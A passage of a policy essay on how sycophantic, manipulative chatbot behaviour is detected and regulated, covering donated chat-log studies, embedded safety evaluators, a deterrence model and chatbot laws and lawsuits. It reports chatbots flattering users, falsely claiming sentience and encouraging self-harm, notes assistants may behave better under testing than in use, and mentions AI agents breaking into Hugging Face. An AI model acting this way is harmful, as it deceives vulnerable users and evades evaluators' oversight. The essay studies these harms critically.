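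Business Ethics (2010) summarises researchers' figures for 216 corporate frauds. Internal governance exposed about 30 per cent of them, and external sources exposed the other 152. Employees, whom the researchers count as external, exposed 17 per cent, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 15 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and clients and competitors together 5 per cent. The article presents these as shares of all cases, but its full list of external sources adds up to about 100 per cent, so the percentages must refer to the 152. On that reading, clients and competitors, the groups that market correction relies on, exposed about eight frauds. Many corporate frauds deceive investors, so customers may have had little to notice. The sample also leaves out every fraud that nobody exposed.

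Dyck and his colleagues explain the pattern by differences in access to information and in financial and reputational incentives. They found that reputation is generally a weak incentive, except for journalists. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that financial incentives encouraged people to expose frauds against the government without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Employees usually have the best information, but 82 per cent of those who exposed a fraud under their own names said that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their duties change significantly.

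Short sellers might take an interest in AI companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was planning to do in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But they profit only if the share price falls, and exposing a fault that customers enjoy may not lower it.

### The detectors for AI assistants

| Detector | What it can see | What it lacks | Who pays |
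|---|---|---|---|
| Families | Changes in a person's mood and habits | Usually, the conversations | Nobody |
| Clinicians | Illness and how it develops | The conversations, and people who never seek help | Health services, insurers and patients |
| Journalists | Whatever victims and leakers bring them | Power to demand records | Readers, advertisers and donors |
| Academic researchers | Public models and logs that users donate | A representative sample of users | Universities, grants and sometimes AI companies |
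| Rival firms | How the public product answers test questions | The other firm's user records | The rival itself |
| Insurers | Claims, and what a firm discloses to get cover | Harm for which nobody claims | Policyholders |
| Staff | Test results and internal arguments | Protection if they speak | The firm |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the firm agrees to show them | Usually, customers' conversations | Donors, or the firm |

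Relatives are often the first to see that something is wrong, but they may not connect it with a chatbot. According to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, partners, friends and family have no way to identify the system's influence. If the café owner suddenly becomes suspicious of her friends, her sister has no reason to ask what her AI assistant has been telling her. Families have mostly drawn attention to the worst outcomes. In 2024, a Florida mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.ai after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died.

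Clinicians, unlike relatives, can compare a patient with others who have the same illness. One review of a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. That count could be too low, because the notes mention a chatbot only if the subject came up, or too high, because the patients might have fallen ill anyway.

Journalists can collect scattered cases and look for a pattern, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries did with nearly 50 crises among ChatGPT users. But their readers expect dramatic stories and are unlikely to be interested in someone who spends two years overconfident about a mediocre business. Academic researchers can study such ordinary effects, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that an approving chatbot makes people less willing to apologise. However, an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't track how a person changes over two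 years.

Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to publicise them. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, and Anthropic reported that both companies' models struggled to some degree with sycophancy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. A shared weakness like this may lead rivals to hold back, since a company that accuses a competitor of flattery invites the same question about its own product. Insurers have a clearer interest in finding harm, because they pay when a claim succeeds. However, they usually learn of a harm through a claim, after somebody else has recognised it, so they are better placed to make a firm take a known harm seriously than to discover a new one.

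Staff come closest to seeing the whole process. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, for example, discussed the flattering GPT-4o update before its release. But speaking to outsiders may put their jobs at risk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

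Outside evaluators are organisations that test AI systems and report on the risks. One of them, the nonprofit METR, is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and computing credits. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit documented how it happened. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the researchers had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. No ChatGPT user could have reported this incident, but it visibly harmed Hugging Face, which had every reason to complain.

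### The 391,000 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of harmful conversations so far. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited people who believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their conversations. Others sent theirs through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, or were referred by journalists who had checked the events described in the logs. The researchers kept the logs of 19 people, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o was used in 81 per cent of the chats, though the researchers could not tell which model nine of the participants had used.

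There was too much text for people to read closely, so a language model labelled each message for 28 features. In a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement 78 per cent of the time. Two researchers also read all 133 messages that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts, and rejected that label for 51 of them.

Sycophancy appeared in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages according to one part of the paper, and in more than 80 per cent according to another. Both figures overstate sycophancy in the ordinary sense, because they count restating what the user has said to show understanding, which good listeners also do. Such restatement appeared in 36 per cent of the chatbots' messages. The more worrying findings are that 37.5 per cent attached grand importance to the user or her ideas, and that 21 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as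 sentient. About 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

The 19 participants sent 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, and one participant died by suicide. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 per cent of these messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after about 10 per cent. After messages about violence, it encouraged the user in a third of cases by one count and in 17 per cent by another.

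After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as others. These exchanges would count as a success in usage figures. But this is only a correlation, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and express more affection.

None of these figures shows how common the harm is. The researchers looked for people who had suffered it and left out logs with no apparent delusions, so the study included only affected users. Its 19 volunteers would represent 190 harmed people if one in ten had volunteered, but 1.9 million if only one in 100,000 had. The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots flatter unharmed users just as often, the high rates of sycophancy do not explain why these 19 people were harmed. Moore and colleagues make both points, and say that their categories describe these participants and should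 not be used to identify other delusional conversations.

The sample also misses people who enjoy the manipulation and have not recognised the harm, unless a relative has. Someone who still believes that her chatbot has revealed a new theory of physics has no reason to join a support group. Even people who recognise the harm may keep using the chatbot. One participant, who had accepted that the chatbot might have lied, wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

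### What outsiders are able to read

An assistant can behave better in tests than in real use, as Volkswagen's software did, without anyone planning it. A researcher usually starts with a new account and a short question, whereas a regular user may have months of stored history. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even a short profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement. Researchers therefore need either real conversations or good imitations of them. *DelusionEval* (2026), a set of tests for behaviour linked to delusions, starts from the observation that existing collections of ordinary chats do not capture the long conversations of vulnerable people.

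Donated logs fill part of the gap by showing what a real person's assistant said over months. Companies are better placed to calculate how often something happens because they hold every conversation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published such estimates. Anthropic estimated that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. But the company chooses the question and the definition, and outsiders cannot check the result. Moore and colleagues also warn that automated counts can mislead because a program may miss euphemisms for suicide.

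Researchers could invite a random sample of users to donate their logs and then follow them for a year. Some would refuse, perhaps those with the most to hide, but the researchers would at least know how many. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of harmful episodes with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that led to no reported harm. This would help detect harms that users do not report, as long as companies defined borderline cases broadly enough to include satisfied users.

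### The evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". As recently as June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report that METR (2026) published on GPT-5.6 Sol.

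The terms since agreed are narrower, particularly at OpenAI, which announced its first four assessors in November.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, and Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
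| Accenture at Anthropic | Models and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work and already does business with Accenture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
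| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests for deception, manipulation and other faults | Six weeks, and no publication of results on unreleased models |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. The right to disclose redactions has already mattered in a separate review that began before the pledges. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its broad conclusions.

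Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the four projects worthwhile but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

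Most of the projects look for models that deceive their makers, help to build weapons or misbehave during training. For manipulation that users enjoy, the more important omission is that none of the published terms gives evaluators access to ordinary customers' conversations. Privacy is a good reason to withhold these conversations, but without them evaluators cannot see the harm. They could instead write questions for the company to run through an automated tool, like the one Anthropic used to analyse 1.5 million conversations, and test that tool on donated logs.

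Transluce's project comes closest to the subject. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that, from December 2026, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect manipulation and other faults. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Such a review could find gaps like the one in April 2025, when OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A second stage, which the two organisations intend for early 2027, would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would address the other failure of April 2025, when OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts.

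### When outside detection can replace complaints

The honesty condition, which weighs a firm's gain from cheating against the likely cost of being found out, does not depend on who makes the discovery. If users discover the fault in a given period with probability u, and outsiders independently with probability v, the overall chance of discovery is

q = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)

The flattering firm in the earlier example gains a tenth of one period's reputation rent by cheating, and would lose a fifth of its future rent if discovered. It stays honest only if q, the chance of discovery in each period, is above 5.6 per cent. With users alone, q is 1 per cent and cheating is profitable. Adding an outside detector with only a 5 per cent chance of success in each period raises q to 5.95 per cent, which is just enough to keep the firm honest. Outsiders can therefore deter a firm from cheating even if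 they would fail to detect it in most periods.

This calculation assumes that one discovery reveals the fault, as it did with Volkswagen. Harm to a few users is much harder to find. If one user in 1,000 is being harmed, a researcher who reads the logs of 100 randomly chosen users has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no case. She would need to read the logs of about 3,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and she would still have to recognise it. In a case like the café owner's, the log would show friendly encouragement but would not show that the café had closed.

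The calculation also assumes that discovery costs the firm something. If customers disagree about whether the behaviour is a harm, and the loss falls from a fifth of the rent to a tenth, q has to exceed 11 per cent to deter cheating. If the loss is less than about 1.1 per cent of the rent, cheating is profitable even when exposure is certain. The loss could realistically be that small for manipulation that people recognise but tolerate, such as the companion chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say.

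Disputed harms also lead to mistaken accusations, which weaken deterrence. Suppose outsiders wrongly accuse an honest firm 2 per cent of the time, and customers cannot tell these accusations from sound ones. Cheating then raises the firm's risk of being accused from 2 to 5.95 per cent, which is too small an increase to keep it honest in this example. Better evidence would make false accusations rarer, but a firm can also dispute what an accurate finding means, as Facebook did when its internal research on teenage girls became public.

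## What regulation and lawsuits can correct

A regulator can punish a company for conduct that no customer has complained about, and a court can order changes that customers would never request. How far either can go depends on how legislators defined the conduct and what somebody has to prove. The café owner's case is a hard test because she is an adult, liked the encouragement, and lost money rather than her health. The last column of the table shows whether each instrument could cover her case while she is still content.

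| Instrument | Conduct covered | Proof required | Who can act | Would her case qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | National authorities | Possibly |
| China's rules on human-like AI (December 2025 draft) | Emotional manipulation and fostering dependence | A breach of the provider's duties | Regulators | Possibly |
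| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | A misleading claim, or substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid | The Commission | Possibly |
| State consumer-protection suits | Misleading claims about safety | Deception or unfairness | Attorneys general | Possibly, if the company misled her |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Manipulative engagement techniques used on minors | A violation, plus injury in private suits | Attorney general and injured people | No |
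| California's SB 243 | Missing disclosures and suicide protocols | Injury in fact | Injured people | No |
| California's SB 1119 | Untested chatbots and flattery of children | A violation, plus actual harm in private suits | Prosecutors, children and parents | Only if the company treats her as a child |
| New York's Article 47 | Missing disclosures and suicide protocols | A violation | Attorney general | No |
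| New York's Article 48 | Twelve features, including flattery of minors | A violation | Attorney general | Only if the company has not established her age |
| Product-liability and wrongful-death suits | Defective design or failure to warn | A defect that caused injury or death | Injured people and families | No |

### Europe's ban and China's rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to banning manipulation itself. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a company may not offer an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. Article 5(1)(b) separately covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social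 or economic situation.

The EU ban on manipulative AI is in some respects well suited to manipulation that pleases users. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban targets influence that people do not notice, and it applies even if nobody intended to manipulate them. A model that learned to flatter from thumbs-up clicks could therefore be illegal even if no user complained.

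An authority would find it hard to penalise the company over the café owner's assistant, because it would have to show what the owner would have done with frank advice, and that the encouragement was likely to cause serious loss. One person's history can hardly establish either point. A randomised comparison of two versions of the assistant could, but only if the company had recorded what users did after the conversation.

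According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also treat AI companions designed to increase engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they use no manipulative or deceptive practices. An app maker can therefore defend a feature as ordinary engagement, and an authority has to show that it is manipulative.

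Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports a €5 million European fine against the companion app Replika under a different law, on data protection. The case was based partly on age checks.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act. Its 2025 consultation covered deceptive interface design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits consumers' weaknesses. Such a law could help against an assistant that flatters people into buying things. It would fit the café owner's case less well, because she signed her lease with a landlord and bought only a subscription from the AI company. Nobody can sue under the Act until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

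China adopted rules for human-like AI services in 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 applied to adults as well as children. It barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of human relationships a design goal, and from leading users into unreasonable decisions through "emotional traps". Providers also had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and had to pass a security assessment once they reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The draft's wording fits the café owner's case better than anything in the American state laws. But a ban on emotional traps gives the regulator wide discretion, and users have little control over how it is used.

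### Rules against flattering children

American state legislators have written more specific rules, mostly for children. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws in place by September. All twelve require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to direct people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Ten add protections for minors, generally including measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence.

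Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which Governor Bob Ferguson signed on 24 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists manipulative techniques that chatbot operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when they know a user is a minor or aim the chatbot at minors. These include simulating loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave, which resembles the appeals that De Freitas and colleagues studied in companion apps. But the law covers techniques that prolong "an emotional relationship", so it may miss the most effective tactic in that study, hinting at something more to say, which worked through curiosity. A prosecutor might still apply the clause on discouraging breaks to such hints.

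Washington's list includes praise only if it is excessive and "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". If a model learned to praise people because they rated praise highly, its maker can argue that nobody designed it to do so.

A breach of Washington's AI companion chatbot law counts as an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can sue, and so can injured people, who can recover their losses. According to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, a judge can increase the award to as much as three times the loss, capped at $25,000. But the Act allows private suits only for injury to a person's "business or property", so parents who paid for in-app purchases have a clearer claim than a teenager who has stopped seeing her friends.

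California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets anyone who suffers "injury in fact" claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. But the law's duties concern disclosures and suicide protocols. It lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement in Washington's and Oregon's laws, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

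SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, fills part of that gap. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). A prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone intended the praise to create attachment. The same requirement covers claims to a special understanding of the child and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

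Since November 2025, New York's first companion law, Article 47, has required chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its successor, Article 48, on 28 October 2026. Article 48 bans outputs that engage in "flattery or sycophancy" with minors. The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* reports that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

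As introduced, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) covered flattery only where a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. It also let injured people sue, and if someone harmed themselves after a chatbot had encouraged it, the court would presume that the chatbot had contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The signed law has a wider ban, but fewer people can enforce it. According to the Indian Express, enforcement is up to the attorney general.

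Some adults may benefit from these laws because companies do not know how old they are. In California, an operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. New York bars the listed features unless the operator has established that the user is not a minor. An adult who declines to prove her age could therefore get a more candid assistant than one who proves it. However, companies have a strong reason to check ages, because California's default settings for children limit use to two hours a day.

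### Agencies and attorneys general

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, can act without a complaint. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone, which let it ask questions that satisfied customers are unlikely to ask. Such studies can be slow. The FTC ordered social media companies to hand over similar information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

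To punish a company, the Commission has to show that the company misled consumers or treated them unfairly. Loring (2026), in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?*, expects scrutiny where a chatbot's design misleads users or omits important information about its incentives. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Covert flattery could meet the avoidance condition, since people cannot easily avoid what they do not notice. The benefits condition would be harder to meet, because the company could point to millions of users who say they like the product.

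On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The complaints come close to describing user-pleasing manipulation. They allege that ChatGPT's agreeable design encourages users to trust it and can lead it to reinforce dangerous beliefs, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

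These suits focus on what OpenAI told the public. If it called ChatGPT safe while knowing otherwise, the states can argue that it deceived every customer, including those who were pleased. That avoids the hardest question in the café owner's case, whether the advice caused her loss. A company could respond to such a suit by making more modest claims without changing the product, although the states are also asking for product changes. Florida brought a similar case in June. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks other plaintiffs will probably use that case as a model, and that it will probably show legislators which chatbot behaviour they might ban.

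### What families can sue for

Individuals who sue mostly rely on older law, arguing that a chatbot was a defective product or that its maker failed to warn them. Before suing, they must recognise an injury and blame the chatbot for it. Felstiner and colleagues expected most disputes to disappear at these steps. In the best-known cases, a death or a breakdown made the injury obvious.

The mother of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI's developer in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, settled her suit and others in January 2026. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Geo News counts dozens of private suits against the company.

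Not all the plaintiffs are bereaved. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who sued OpenAI in November 2025, believed for about three weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough because ChatGPT had convinced him of it. He learned otherwise after describing it to Google's Gemini. Until then, his usage would have looked like that of a devoted customer. His case suggests that enthusiastic users can become plaintiffs, at least when they can check one assistant's claims with another.

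A newer suit tests whether a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot under California law. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that Gemini had diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She did not attempt suicide. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini, and she once asked it how to stop her "addiction", according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. Google replied that it had built crisis protections into its AI search features. The suit includes a claim under the state's companion chatbot law, which covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs. If the claim succeeds, the law will cover products with far more users than Replika.

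Even after recognising the harm, the café owner would probably lose a lawsuit over it. Product-liability law in most American states covers bodily injury and property damage, but usually leaves purely financial losses to contract law, where the company writes the terms.

### Duties that do not wait for a complaint

A law can instead require a company to look for harm before anyone reports it. Starting in July 2027, SB 1119 requires an operator to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. The assessment must describe its methods and results, and the operator must take and document measures that reasonably reduce the risks.

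Such a duty might have changed OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update. Because the update materially changed the model's behaviour, the new law would have required OpenAI to assess whether the update could cause children severe psychological harm, however much users liked it. But operators choose their own tests, and those tests could miss flattery, as OpenAI's did.

Laws that require testing also correct a perverse effect of lawsuits. A company that studies whether its assistant manipulates people may create documents that later persuade a jury, as Facebook's research on teenage girls showed. A company that faces only lawsuits may therefore prefer not to do the research, but it cannot protect itself that way if the law requires the research.

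Prosecutors can add to the pressure by seeking penalties under SB 1119 of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Families can sue only for actual harm, which must exceed $1,000 if it is financial and be serious if it is emotional. Suppose a flattering chatbot seriously harms 20,000 children. If one family in a hundred connects the harm with the chatbot and recovers $50,000, the company pays $10 million. If prosecutors prove negligence towards all 20,000, it could pay $100 million. A one-in-ten chance of that penalty would add $10 million to the company's expected cost, as much as all the private suits together.

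Prosecutors still need evidence, and California hopes to get some of it from audits. The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required operators to undergo independent audits, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law dropped that requirement. SB 1119 restored it, and an auditor must check compliance every two years and before any substantial modification that raises the risk to children. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the state has also created a general framework for AI audits and a registry of auditors, with standards for their independence. These audits carry legal weight, unlike the evaluations by outsiders whom Anthropic and OpenAI invited in.

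The audits have two weaknesses in catching flattery. Existing chatbots need no audit until January 2029, by which time companies will have replaced today's models. After that, any audit between the regular ones depends on the operator's own risk assessment, so a company that believes an update is harmless would not need one.

Disclosure is cheaper than testing but less effective. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that an AI had written the advice did not weaken its influence. Washington will make operators publish how many users they referred to crisis services in the previous year. A similar figure for how often an assistant gives way to unfounded claims, measured on a fixed set of conversations, would help customers who care about candour. None of the requirements Tobey and colleagues describe includes such a figure.

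### Objections and replies

New York bans flattery without defining it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The industry group Tech:NYC warns that companies might respond by cutting minors off from tutoring, homework help and career platforms (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*).

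The objection is strong if a single reply can count as a violation, because detectors like those Jiang and colleagues tested would mostly flag non-sycophantic replies unless sycophancy were common. A better rule would limit how often an assistant flatters across thousands of test conversations, without penalizing individual replies. Under California's wording, a court can at least judge whether praise is disproportionate to its context, and the duty is only to take reasonable measures.

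**Free speech.** Tech:NYC also argues that the vague wording may violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. A ban on flattery regulates what a product says, and the court in the Setzer case did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. Testing requirements look safer but could also be challenged. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services report on whether they might expose children to harmful content, because it forced companies to express opinions. SB 1119 calls for assessments of harm rather than content, but companies could make a similar argument against it.

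Banning flattery for everyone would be paternalistic, because many adults enjoy an agreeable assistant and some need comfort more than criticism. Most of the new laws avoid this problem by protecting only minors. For adults, a legislature could require tests, published results and a candid setting that is easy to find, and let users choose. That respects their preferences but helps least those who don't know they are being flattered. A narrower rule could cover only manipulation that people would reject once they understood it.

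**Capture.** Regulated companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to get key products exempted. Coverage also depends on how a law defines a companion. California and Washington define one by its capabilities, while Oregon uses a narrower definition based on behaviour (Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws*, 2026). If a general assistant fell outside the definition, the law would not cover the kind of product most people ask for advice.

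Industry involvement has not always produced a weak law. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it (CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026), while OpenAI publicly supported the bill by the time Newsom signed it (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. SB 1119 is milder but includes audits and a right for families to sue.

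The rules on manipulation focus on children, and the crisis protocols focus on suicide. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked Washington legislators to extend the bill's ban on manipulative techniques to all users, because many adults are vulnerable too. The ban in the House's final text still covered only minors. Starting with children is practical because legislators of both parties agree on protecting them and the law already limits their choices. But an assistant that encourages a bad investment or a needless divorce mainly harms adults.

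### Whether legal pressure worked faster than lost customers

OpenAI acted faster than any court when users objected to a fault they could see. It began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days, without a lawsuit, and was just as quick to bring GPT-4o back when customers asked for it that August.

Legal pressure took weeks or months to produce changes, and many users had not asked for them. OpenAI launched parental controls at the end of September 2025, about five weeks after the Raine family sued, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, 13 months after Setzer's mother sued. Market correction would not have led the company to turn away customers who wanted to stay.

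Both companies were responding to more than a lawsuit. The FTC had opened its inquiry in September 2025, California was passing SB 243, and the deaths had drawn heavy press coverage. The changes may be less effective than they sound. The watchdog Common Sense Media said in October 2026 that some protections in ChatGPT's version for teenagers did not work as intended, Arab News reports. The state laws that name flattery or excessive praise had not yet taken effect, so companies had at most begun to prepare for them.

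The clearest changes concerned children and people in crisis, while assistants changed little for other adults. One possible exception is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, when the company already faced several lawsuits over conversations with that model. Fear of further claims may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop GPT-4o because so few people still chose it.
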